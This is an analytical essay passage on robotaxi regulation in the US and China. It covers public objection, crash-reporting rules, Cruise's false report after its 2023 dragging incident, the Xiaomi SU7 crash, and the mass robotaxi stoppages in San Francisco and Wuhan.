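The commission postponed its vote twice. On 10 August 2023 it heard more than six hours of public comment, much of it about cars obstructing emergency crews (Connecticut Public, 2023). It then voted 3 to 1 to let Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, charge for driverless rides at any hour. The city's fire chief had counted 55 incidents since January in which cars stopped in the street, drove erratically or got in the way of first responders, according to Local News Matters' *Advocates, critics divide over safety of robotaxis* (2023). Taxi and ride-hailing drivers also spoke against the companies because they feared for their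 jobs, Automotive Dive noted.

John Reynolds, one of the commissioners who voted in favour, said the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but that he believed they could make roads safer. Reynolds had once been a lawyer for Cruise, and the campaign group Consumer Watchdog objected to a former employee voting on the company's permit (*The California Public Utilities Commission Oks Driverless Expansion Despite Incomplete Safety Record*).

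The vote changed less than the dispute over it suggests. Both companies could already carry passengers without a driver at any hour if they didn't charge, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). A refusal would have cost them revenue but left the cars on the streets.

San Francisco asked the commission to suspend its decision and rehear the case, then sued in a state appeals court in December 2023. The court upheld Waymo's permit on 14 January 2025. The city had argued that self-driving cars crash more often than average human drivers. The judges rejected the figure behind this claim because it extrapolated from limited data and ignored factors such as whether the human drivers were in rural areas, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo's San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court's Safety Nod* (2025).

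Waymo kept growing while the case was pending. In February 2024, four local public bodies and a group of San Francisco taxi workers protested its plan to expand into Los Angeles and down the Peninsula. Another 81 responses supported the plan, according to the CPUC's approval letter (2024). The commission paused the request for further review and approved it about a week later, as the Washington Examiner's *Waymo gets green light to expand driverless cars* (2024) reported.

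Objectors also tried to change who regulates self-driving cars. State senator Dave Cortese proposed a bill to give California's cities control over them, but shelved it and planned to try again, according to Government Technology. The industry's trade association argued that the bill could have left neighbouring cities with different rules.

### Where objectors have won

Washington, D.C. has no state government above it, so its council has the power that San Francisco lacked, although Congress can overrule it. Waymo announced in March 2025 that it would carry passengers there in 2026, but D.C. law required a human driver in the car. In October 2026 Janeese Lewis George, a council member and the presumptive next mayor, called it "irresponsible" to rush legalisation when AI was expected to eliminate jobs (Prince Of Petworth, 2026, *JLG*). Another member, Charles Allen, released a revised bill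 on 11 November to let robotaxis operate in the city (Key, 2026, *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028*). The bill stalled in committee within days, amid arguments over jobs and public safety (Collins, 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*).

New York's opponents had a similar advantage, because state law already did not allow cars with nobody at the wheel. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed to allow commercial robotaxi services outside New York City. Taxi drivers' and transport workers' groups opposed this, and Hochul dropped the proposal in February for lack of support in the legislature. In both places robotaxis needed a new law, so the objectors could win by preventing a vote, whereas objectors in Texas would need to get a new law passed.

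Ballot measures let voters refuse without persuading any official. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, which house the computers that run AI. They sided against the data centres in nearly every one, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

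The data centre votes were effective because American local governments usually control land use. A town in Texas could hold a similar vote on robotaxis, but the state has barred cities from regulating them. Even the data centre votes have a limited effect, since a company can build in another town and people in the first town can still use AI.

Truck drivers' objections have had mixed results. The Teamsters union, which represents many drivers, backed California bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person on board heavy driverless trucks. The legislature passed both, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them. The union lost little at first, because the state's existing rules kept these trucks off the road until 2026. When the DMV changed the rules, Teamsters California sued it, as Chenoweth reported in August. The union went from defending the state's rules to challenging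 them, which is usually harder.

Street protests in Los Angeles had a quicker but smaller effect. During demonstrations against immigration raids in June 2025, protesters smashed, spray-painted and burned at least six Waymo cars. Some activists claimed that the company shared camera footage with the police. Waymo suspended its downtown service and paused it again during later protests, but no federal regulation followed, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). Because the protests were about immigration, they are poor evidence of what street protests against robotaxis could achieve.

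Fear of losing work may also discourage people from objecting through official channels. *Perceiving AI as labor replacing reduces democratic legitimacy* (2026) describes two experiments, with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Participants received a message that presented AI as either replacing jobs or creating them. Those who received the job-replacement message reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and less willingness to engage politically with future AI developments. The experiments measured what people said soon after the message, and an actual threat to someone's job could have the opposite effect. Unions may matter partly because they can keep pressing a case when individual members have given up.

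### Complaints in Wuhan

Wuhan's taxi drivers could not vote against the city's leaders in a competitive election. They also had no independent union, because China allows only one trade union federation, which the Communist Party controls. They could still complain online, talk to the press and petition officials.

In late June 2024 a Wuhan taxi company appealed for lower taxes and for limits on robotaxis and ride-hailing cars, NBC San Diego reported. The company claimed it had stopped operating four of its 159 cars, though CNBC could not verify the document containing the appeal. In a signed statement, the company, Wuhan Jianshe, complained that technology "makes the lower class hungry" and called for more restrictions on where driverless cars could go, according to Fortune's *China's gig workers stress over their incomes* (2024).

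Price was a large part of the grievance. A 10-kilometre ride cost 4 to 16 yuan in one of Baidu's cars and 18 to 30 yuan in an ordinary ride-hailing car, according to Sixth Tone's *Baidu's Mass Robotaxi Rollout Stirs Heated Debate in China*. China Services Info reported that on one longer trip the passenger paid 26.52 yuan after a discount of 109.52 yuan, about 80% of the full fare. Baidu's chief executive put its fleet at only 1% of the city's taxis, and the city had warned in May that the ride-hailing trade already had too many drivers. Robotaxis therefore probably explained only a small part of the drivers' lost income, although Baidu planned to expand the fleet quickly.

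Other residents complained about traffic on the city's online message board, describing robotaxis that crawled, stopped at random or froze while turning. Some wanted to ban them at rush hour. The administration of the city's development zone replied that the traffic police occasionally called in the company's managers and passed on the complaints, according to the newspaper Qianjiang Evening News. Baidu dismissed some of the complaints as "malicious", according to Sixth Tone's *In Wuhan, Robotaxis Put China's Self-Driving Ambitions to the Test*.

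On 7 July a robotaxi hit a pedestrian, who Baidu said had crossed against a red light. Video of the scene spread a local argument nationwide. Officials responded on 10 July, according to TMTPost's *Wuhan Transport Bureau Says Driving Industry Remains Stable* (2024). They called the taxi trade "relatively stable" and said Baidu had about 400 robotaxis in the city, not the 1,000 claimed online. The city did not answer Bloomberg's questions about jobs, and the industry ministry declined to comment for Reuters' *China's drivers fret as robotaxis pick up pace — and passengers*. One veteran driver told Sixth Tone that "concerns and complaints mean nothing."

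That driver was probably too pessimistic. If the freeze on approvals in late 2024 was meant to calm the public, as The Star reported, then drivers with no formal right to object won a longer interruption than San Francisco won with a lawsuit. But the interruption was entirely up to the authorities. Officials had publicly denied that there was a problem, and the drivers could not have appealed when approvals resumed.

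Chinese officials have reasons to respond to the public even though they don't face competitive elections. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent online requests for help to 2,103 county governments. About a third replied. Counties were considerably more likely to reply when the writer threatened collective action or a complaint to higher officials. This result fits what happened in Wuhan, where the drivers' complaints gained force once the whole country was discussing them. It also suggests that a few quiet complaints about a real hazard may get no answer.

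### Why people in democracies accept AI less

People in democracies have more ways to object to AI, and they also seem to like it less. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) compares countries' scores on the EIU's Democracy Index with their average answers to an online survey. The survey covered 48,340 adults in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The table shows how much each outcome changes when a country's democracy score is one point higher.

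| Outcome | Democracy score alone | After adjusting for other factors |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of AI | -0.133 | -0.046 |
| Belief that AI is trustworthy | -0.173 | -0.068 |
| Trust in AI | -0.179 | -0.044, statistically no different from zero |

The other factors are income, education, age, sex and AI literacy, which covers knowledge of AI, confidence in using it and whether people have had training. Respondents rated their acceptance from "not at all" to "completely". A country five points higher on the democracy index would score about 0.67 points lower on acceptance before the adjustment and 0.23 points lower after it. The adjusted effect is modest, with acceptance about a quarter of a standard deviation lower for each standard deviation increase in democracy.

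The adjusted figures are fragile because they use 11 explanatory variables for only 47 countries. Adjusting for AI literacy is also problematic, because people who like AI are more likely to learn to use it. Income is a serious rival explanation. People in emerging economies accept AI more, and when Kiss and Rosa-García adjusted only for whether a country was an emerging economy, the democracy coefficient for acceptance shrank from -0.133 to -0.071. The respondents also came from online panels, whose members in poorer countries are probably younger, more urban and better educated than the general population.

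Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people under less democratic governments might accept AI more because they are used to unexplained decisions, defer to authority, or defend the institutions they live under. Any of these would make the acceptance sincere, but it would not necessarily reflect a judgement that AI works well. People may also approve of AI because they have seen new technology arrive along with rising incomes.

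Respondents may also have given guarded answers, a possibility Kiss and Rosa-García did not test. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019) measured this in China with list experiments, in which respondents say how many statements they agree with but not which ones. Some see one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the groups' averages estimates the share of people who agree with it. Support for the government was about 25 percentage points lower with this method than with direct questions. In Russia, however, Timothy Frye and colleagues (2017) used the same method and found that most of Vladimir Putin's reported popularity in early 2015 was real.

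Respondents' fear of answering frankly probably doesn't explain most of the pattern for AI. Kiss and Rosa-García repeated their analysis without China, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Egypt, four of the places where respondents might have most to fear. The negative link between democracy and acceptance became stronger, with an adjusted coefficient of -0.068. They also cite a study of eight European countries, where few people would be afraid to criticise AI to a pollster. People in the flawed democracies had a more positive attitude to AI than people in the full democracies, though they did not have more trust in AI products.

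Habit and approval are harder to tell apart, because both would produce the same answers in a single survey. The Wuhan case suggests that neither prevents people from objecting once a technology affects their income or commute. A country's general enthusiasm for AI therefore poorly predicts how people will react to a particular use of it. Surveys also cannot show whether low acceptance slows adoption, since officials may ignore it and people may use technology they distrust.

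### Whether objection helps or only delays

Critics think such objections mostly delay useful technology. In the opinion article *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, Carney (2026) blames the industry that profits from car accident injuries for holding back safer cars. Protests against Waymo's expansion in California led to a brief pause, but the state approved Waymo's request in March 2024, which supports the critics' view.

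If robotaxis are safer than human drivers, delaying them also injures people, but nobody can know in advance who will be hurt. Hearings therefore draw taxi drivers, who know what they stand to lose, but not the people delay would injure, so public comment will tend to understate the harm from delay. Companies with money to lobby partly make up for this.

Defenders answer that objectors notice hazards that companies and regulators have missed or played down. Their best example is San Francisco's fire department, which warned in 2023 that robotaxis were blocking emergency crews. Waymo's cars blocked crews on a much larger scale during the city's blackout in December 2025. California had responded to the earlier warnings in 2024 with a law, written by the San Francisco legislator Phil Ting, that lets emergency services order driverless cars out of an area. But the relevant requirements didn't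 apply until July 2026, after the blackout.

The same dispute also shows that objectors can be wrong, as San Francisco was about its crash figure. Objectors seem most useful when they report what they have seen themselves, as the fire crews did. A regulator would probably gain more from objections if it had to answer such reports before granting a permit, rather than only listen to them.

Defenders also argue that people accept a technology for longer if they have had a chance to fight over it. There is some evidence for this in San Francisco, where polls by GrowSF, a local political group, found that support for robotaxis rose from under half of voters in 2023 to about two-thirds in 2025. But the voters had lost the fight, and many had since ridden in the cars, which may explain the change better than the hearings do.

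A long public argument does not reliably make a technology last, because it can end in rejection as well as acceptance. West Germans fought over nuclear power in courts, in elections and at building sites from the 1970s, and Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023. France never put its reactor programme to a parliamentary vote and still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power.

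Whether a delay counts as a failure also depends on why people object. A safety problem may have a technical solution, and once it is solved, further delay gains nothing. A taxi driver five years from retirement benefits from every year of delay, even if robotaxis eventually arrive. Younger drivers benefit mainly if they or the government use the time to prepare for other work.

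## How accidents and failures become known

A robotaxi has no driver to describe a crash. Passengers and fire crews can say what they saw, but the fullest record is the car's own data, and in every country the company that runs the car gets it first. Countries differ in what the company must then hand over, whether officials share it, and who else can find out what happened.

### Who must report, and how quickly

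| Place | What companies must report | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Crashes above a set severity with automation switched on | Five days if serious, otherwise the middle of the next month | Monthly data, minus details that companies claim are confidential |
| California, since 2026 | The same crashes, plus system failures, immobilised cars and distance driven | As above for crashes, monthly or quarterly for the rest | Collision reports, which the state has long posted online |
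| European Union | Safety-critical events involving fully automated vehicles | One month, plus a yearly report | Little, since the reports go to approval authorities and the European Commission |
| United Kingdom, once its 2024 law is fully in force | Whatever the government specifies in regulations | Set by regulations | A yearly government report and inspectors' findings |
| China, for tests and demonstrations | Deaths, serious injuries and wrecked vehicles | 24 hours, to the city or province | No national crash database |

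In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road safety regulator, ordered a list of companies to report crashes. The list had 106 companies in May 2026. The order covers self-driving systems and Level 2 systems, which steer and brake but need an attentive driver. A crash counts if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the impact. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the time allowed for reporting starts when a company hears of a crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not checked the facts. A company that reports late or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million.

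That 2025 version loosened the rules. Companies now have five days instead of one to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag or involves a pedestrian or cyclist. For self-driving cars, this also applies to crashes after which a vehicle needs towing. Self-driving companies report milder crashes monthly, but can leave out most minor bumps in which another vehicle hit theirs. NHTSA estimated in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that companies would file 9,574 reports a year and spend about 19,200 hours on them, down from 31,300. It turned down requests for data on near misses and total mileage, and for independent checks of what companies report.

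The order defines a crash as a physical impact, so it would not have covered a stoppage like the one in Wuhan unless a car had hit something.

How much the public learns about a crash depends a good deal on the company, which may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating within its approved conditions, and the written account. The written account is usually the most informative. For most of a year Tesla was the only operator of self-driving cars to withhold all its accounts, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. Tesla released them in May 2026. The system was not at fault in most of the crashes, but at least two happened while remote operators were driving the car, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Tesla still withholds nearly all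 its accounts of driver-assistance crashes, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none, Electrek found.

NHTSA cannot share the withheld text with state governments either. Texas, which now authorises robotaxi companies, sees the same redacted data as everyone else.

The reports also contain errors. According to NHTSA, some companies had labelled driver-assistance systems as self-driving ones and vice versa. Several Tesla reports arrived "several months or more" after the crashes. Tesla blamed a data-collection fault, which it said it had since fixed (Claims Journal (2025)). NHTSA opened an audit and described the late reports as "numerous" (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025)). When the agency asked Tesla about its new robotaxi service in Austin, Tesla requested confidential treatment, and no public version of its answers was available (Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought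 Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025)). Tesla made a similar request in March 2026 about eight incidents it had reported (Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026)).

California long gave companies ten days to report any collision that caused damage or injury, but the rule covered only cars on testing permits, not robotaxis in fully approved service (California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Collisions*). The state's 2026 rules align collision reports with the federal order and add monthly and quarterly data, with the first quarterly reports due by 30 September (California DMV (2026)). Companies must now report cars that become immobilised and answer a police notice of a traffic violation within 72 hours (Inside Global Tech). California also stopped collecting counts of "disengagements", when a test driver took over. The California DMV concluded that these counts,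 which included routine and precautionary takeovers, gave no meaningful insight into safety.

The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles create an early warning system for regulators but give the public little information. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act goes further by creating inspectors who investigate crashes to find causes rather than assign blame, as Britain already does for aircraft and trains. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information from the government or give it false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously hurt. These rules have not yet been applied to a real crash.

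China's 2021 rules on tests and demonstrations require a car to keep data from at least the 90 seconds before an accident. After a serious accident, the company must tell city or provincial authorities within 24 hours. It must send them a full written analysis within five working days of the police deciding who was responsible, and those authorities report to the ministries. On paper this is faster than the American order. But the local governments that receive the reports also compete for the companies' investment. Separate rules on vehicle data, also from 2021, treat video from outside the car that shows faces or number plates as "important data", which companies must store in China and cannot send abroad without a security assessment. These rules protect privacy, but they also make it harder for a foreign regulator to examine a Chinese crash.

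### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, later reconstructed the company's response from more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 employees and contractors, in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC).

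Cruise's staff reached the scene within about 15 minutes, and one contractor photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer told colleagues in a company chat channel about the dragging. More than 100 employees had received this information before Cruise began briefing officials that day. But its leaders were preoccupied with the first news reports, which blamed their car and, like the fire department's statement, left out the Nissan.

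Cruise gave different accounts to different audiences on 3 October.

| Audience | What Cruise provided that day | When the audience learned of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco police, fire and transport agencies | The full 45-second video, without technical problems | The same day |
| NHTSA | A briefing with a faulty video link, then the full video, then a written report without the dragging | From the video it received that day |
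| California DMV | A briefing with a faulty video link | By mid-October, from another agency |
| CPUC | A phone call that, according to its staff, left out the dragging | 19 October |
| Journalists | A 21-second clip that left out the dragging, and a statement that the car had stopped immediately | 6 October, from Forbes |

Before the NHTSA briefing, a Cruise lawyer called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly", according to a colleague's notes. But the team planned to play the video and wait for questions rather than bring up the dragging. When the video link failed, nobody on the team mentioned the dragging. Only the city agencies saw the whole video clearly, and they asked about the dragging.

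Aaron Peskin, the president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, then told a Forbes reporter that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise decided not to answer the reporter's questions because it feared another round of coverage, and Forbes published the story on 6 October. Five days later Cruise sent NHTSA its required ten-day report, which still left out the dragging. Cruise's first report to describe the dragging was dated 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024.

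Whether Cruise meant to deceive is disputed. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. It pointed out that Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video within hours, which would be odd if the company were hiding the dragging. A paralegal had been mainly responsible for the written reports. But Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), a law professor, noted that Quinn Emanuel's report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but left out those of General Motors.

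In November 2024 Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission concerns the written report, where the case for deliberate omission seems strongest because NHTSA's form explicitly requested details from after the crash. It is weaker evidence about the briefings. To avoid a trial, a company may also admit to more than a jury would have found.

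The penalties came from four government bodies.

- The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing both the car's behaviour and the omission.
- The CPUC fined it $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days during which it withheld information (Claims Journal (2024)). Cruise had first offered $75,000.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra reporting. Cruise also had to correct reports on four earlier, less serious crashes.
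- Federal prosecutors imposed a $500,000 fine and a three-year agreement under which they can still bring the charge if Cruise breaks the terms.

The fines totaled about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for a company in which General Motors had invested more than $10 billion. The suspension did far more damage. Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere, recalled 950 vehicles and cut about a quarter of its staff, and in December 2024 General Motors ended its robotaxi business.

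The omission from Cruise's written reports became known because Cruise had to brief several bodies that were independent of one another, and one of them included people with no reason to protect the company. No regulator uncovered it. Peskin and the reporter could speak without anyone's permission. The system was less robust than this may suggest, though, because almost everyone relied on the same video, which Cruise had supplied.

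### The Xiaomi crash

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7, an electric car from the Chinese phone maker, hit a concrete barrier on a motorway in Anhui province and caught fire. Three university students died. The car had been using a driver-assistance feature as it approached roadworks that closed its lane. The feature was a Level 2 system, so the driver was legally responsible for watching the road.

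Photographs of the burnt car and questions from the victims' relatives spread online before the company said much. On 1 April Xiaomi published a log of the last minutes. According to the log, the car was travelling at 116 kilometres an hour with driver assistance on when it warned of an obstacle. The driver took over about a second later, and the car hit the barrier at roughly 97 kilometres an hour, between two and four seconds after the warning. Xiaomi said it had given its data to the police but could not say whether the doors had opened, because it had not had access to the car.

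Xiaomi's disclosure was more detailed than what Cruise told the public in the first three weeks after its own crash. Xiaomi is a listed company with millions of customers, and silence was already hurting it. But Xiaomi chose what to publish, and outsiders had no official filing to check it against. Chinese newspapers reported the crash widely and asked whether the system gave drivers enough time to react, which readers could already work out from the log.

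The industry ministry responded with rules for the whole industry and said little about the crash. In mid-April it called in about 60 carmakers and told them to test driver assistance thoroughly, state its limits clearly and stop exaggerating what it could do. In September 2025, within six months of the crash, the market regulator announced that Xiaomi would recall nearly 117,000 SU7s and update their software, because the driver assistance might not recognise or respond properly to some extreme situations.

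That same month, six government departments began a three-month campaign against false advertising and malicious attacks in online writing about cars. Carmakers do face paid smear campaigns, but the government's effort may also discourage drivers from posting about real faults.

Censorship is better documented for the high-speed train crash near Wenzhou in July 2011, which killed 40 people. China Digital Times, a website based in California, published leaked instructions telling Chinese news organisations not to investigate the cause. Workers buried part of the wreck within a day, then dug it up after an outcry online. Newspapers kept reporting until a stricter order came about a week after the crash. That December, after millions of people had already read about the crash, the central government published an investigation that blamed faulty signalling equipment and poor management, and named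 54 officials as responsible.

### Ceilings on accident deaths

Known scandals are a poor guide to how often officials hide accidents, because successful cover-ups don't become public. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang (2017) found a way to detect hidden deaths in aggregate. In 2004 China's central government gave each province yearly ceilings on accidental deaths in several categories. Officials whose province exceeded a ceiling were less likely to be promoted.

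If a province has a ceiling of 1,000 deaths, accurate counts of 990 and 1,010 should be about equally common, since nobody can control accidents that precisely. But Fisman and Wang found that reported deaths were often just below the ceiling and rarely just above it, with a sharp break in every category. The most natural explanation is that officials adjusted the figures. Some may have reduced real deaths at the end of the year, such as by closing dangerous mines, but this would be unlikely to produce such a sharp break at the ceiling.

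Reported deaths fell more in provinces that also gave city officials safety incentives. Fisman and Wang take this as a sign that incentives work better when they apply at several levels of government. It is hard to know how much of the fall was real, because the incentives give city officials more reason both to prevent deaths and to hide them.

Another study, by Guoqing Hu and colleagues (2011), suggests that the gap in road deaths, the category closest to self-driving cars, was large. Police figures showed the death rate from traffic injuries falling by 27% between 2002 and 2007, while death registrations showed it rising by 8%. By 2007 the registered rate was more than twice the police rate. Part of the gap exists because the police counted only people who died within seven days of a crash, but that doesn't easily explain why the trends went in opposite directions.

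Officials in democracies hide failures too. Australian officials misled the ombudsman about Robodebt, and companies can also mislead their regulators, as Cruise did. Regimes differ most in who can expose what is hidden. A failure is more likely to come out if several people can each reveal it. Suppose a report must pass through three offices in turn, and each passes it on 80% of the time. It reaches the top about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). If three people instead know about the failure, and each independently has a 40% chance of making it public, it comes out 78% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Most of that advantage disappears if a government can silence all three at once, or if a company gives them all the same edited video.

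### Monitors that local officials cannot edit

A central government can bypass local officials by collecting data directly. Chinese cities used to report their own air quality, and their officials' careers depended partly on the results. Dalia Ghanem and Junjie Zhang (2014) found that about half the cities they studied reported suspicious numbers of days just inside the official threshold for clean air. From 2012 the central government introduced automatic monitors that sent readings straight to Beijing, and it published the readings online almost immediately.

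Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the different dates on which cities made the switch. They made 654 comparisons of reported levels of PM10, a measure of fine dust and soot, immediately before and after the switches. Changing an office's equipment does not change actual pollution, so a jump in the readings that day measures the error in the old ones.

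Reported pollution immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher, so the old figures had missed about a quarter of the pollution that the new ones recorded (1 - 1/1.35 = 0.26). Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose, which suggests that people had been protecting themselves too little because they trusted the old figures. Some of the error may have come from poor instruments rather than dishonest officials, and the study cannot fully separate the two.

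The central government had its own reasons to act. Smog had become a public grievance, and since 2008 the American embassy in Beijing had been posting pollution readings from its roof that were often much worse than the official ones. The embassy was one of the few bodies in the city that could publish such figures without fear of punishment.

Some cheating continued after automation. In 2016 environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton into the intakes of monitors to lower the readings, and a court later convicted them. But blocking a sensor is riskier than changing a number in a spreadsheet, because it leaves physical evidence.

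Electric vehicles in China must send their position, speed, battery condition and dozens of other readings to government-backed monitoring platforms, the Associated Press reported in 2018. Most Chinese robotaxis are electric, so a company or city official would find it hard to hide a serious crash from a ministry that wanted to look. The data goes to officials, and passengers cannot consult it when choosing between robotaxi companies. China's air quality readings, by contrast, were published online, and people used them to decide when to wear a mask.

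## What happens after a failure: the robotaxi stoppages in Wuhan and San Francisco

Large numbers of robotaxis stopped in traffic in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026. In both cases the cars belonged to the country's best-known operator and blocked busy roads, and as far as is known, nobody was injured. These similarities make the two cases fairly good for comparing how governments respond to a failure.

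| | San Francisco, Waymo | Wuhan, Baidu |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Afternoon of 20 December 2025 | 20:57 on 31 March 2026 |
| Stated cause | Too many requests to remote staff during a power cut | "System failure", with no further detail |
| Scale | 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, among 829 cars | At least 100 cars |
| Injuries | No reports of any | None, according to the police |
| First public explanation | Waymo, within three days | Wuhan police, the next day |
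| Inquiries | State regulators, and a city hearing on 2 March | City investigation and a national review |
| What the public can read | Waymo's filing, a transcript and officials' testimony | A short police notice |
| Remedy | Software update, new alerts and more staff for emergencies | Changes that Baidu has not described |
| Service back | The next day in most areas | August, in three districts |
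| Effect on other companies | Almost none | No new permits until July |

### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. A Waymo car treats a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes it first waits for a remote assistant to confirm that it can go. In a filing to the CPUC, Waymo (2026) said that its cars had handled the dark lights from noon until about 5 pm. Requests for confirmation then rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stood still at junctions.

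Queueing explains why the trouble came so suddenly. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). If all 70 are on duty and each request takes 30 seconds, they can answer 140 a minute. At 100 requests a minute, few cars wait. At 200, the queue grows by 60 a minute and reaches 300 cars after five minutes. A system like this can handle several small outages without showing how close it is to failing.

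At 5:46 pm Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended its service about nine minutes later. That evening Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*.

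Waymo explained itself quickly. By 22 December it had promised to adapt its technology to such events, according to Fortune (2025). Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the problem an "operational management failure". Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), posted on 23 December, described the backlog and announced an update that alerts cars when an area has lost power, so that they send fewer requests for help. The company also said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but did not disclose how many times they had stopped.

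### How the number of stops became public

The CPUC could take up the question in a proceeding it had begun in August 2025 to revise its rules on robotaxi passenger services. On 6 January the judge in charge, Robert Mason, sent the companies a list of questions about the blackout, and three days later he put them to Waymo in open session. Waymo's lawyer said the number of stops was a trade secret because anyone who compared it with a map of the dark traffic lights could work out how heavily Waymo uses its fleet. Mason asked whether even the raw number was confidential and noted that the commission had never ruled on such claims, according to the CPUC's *Reporter's Transcript* (2026).

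On the same record, a ride-hailing driver described being stuck behind a frozen Waymo car, and a board member of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance called the blackout a possible "dress rehearsal" for an earthquake. Mason also asked Waymo's competitors whether their cars had stopped. Tesla said its cars, which have drivers, had kept running. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, said it had not had time to prepare an answer.

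Waymo published the figures on 30 January, 41 days after the blackout. In more than 96% of the 1,593 stops, the car resumed driving by itself. Waymo added that some of the stops were unrelated to dark traffic lights, and it reserved the right to keep similar data secret in future. The disclosure was therefore a concession to pressure and did not settle whether such data must be made public.

KQED and the county transportation authority both misread the figure in the filing, reporting that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Only 829 had been in the area, so many must have stopped more than once. Readers can catch this mistake only because the filing is public.

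City supervisors held their own hearing on 2 March. Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the Department of Emergency Management, said that her staff had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times on the day of the stoppage and had once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. She complained that emergency crews were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for the cars. Waymo said it knew of only two cars that emergency crews had moved, while its own staff or tow trucks had collected 62. The company apologised but would not say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

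The committee then closed the matter without ordering anything, because the city cannot regulate robotaxis (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, *Land Use and Transportation Committee Meeting Minutes*, 2026). The strictest new requirement came from an existing state law, which since 1 July has required operators to connect emergency crews to a human within 30 seconds.

Both of California's regulators said they were looking into the blackout, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Neither suspended Waymo's permits over it, and CPUC staff approved a larger service area for the company in August. The commissioner in charge published a proposed decision on the new passenger rules on 4 September, more than eight months after the blackout.

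By then San Francisco had turned to Congress. On 28 July Lurie, who had promoted Waymo's growth in the city, backed a bill by Representative Kevin Mullin on how self-driving cars behave around emergency crews, according to *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026). Waymo cars had also been involved in traffic jams on 4 July. To get binding rules, the city thus had to appeal to both the state and Congress, which has yet to pass any law on the subject.

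### The Wuhan stoppage

In Wuhan, Baidu's cars stopped on main roads and elevated expressways. The doors could open, but some passengers stayed inside because traffic was passing close by, and some waited nearly two hours, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). TechNode reported that the emergency button did not work for some passengers and the hotline was busy, and that other vehicles hit several of the stalled cars. Police and Baidu staff had got everyone out by the early hours of 1 April.

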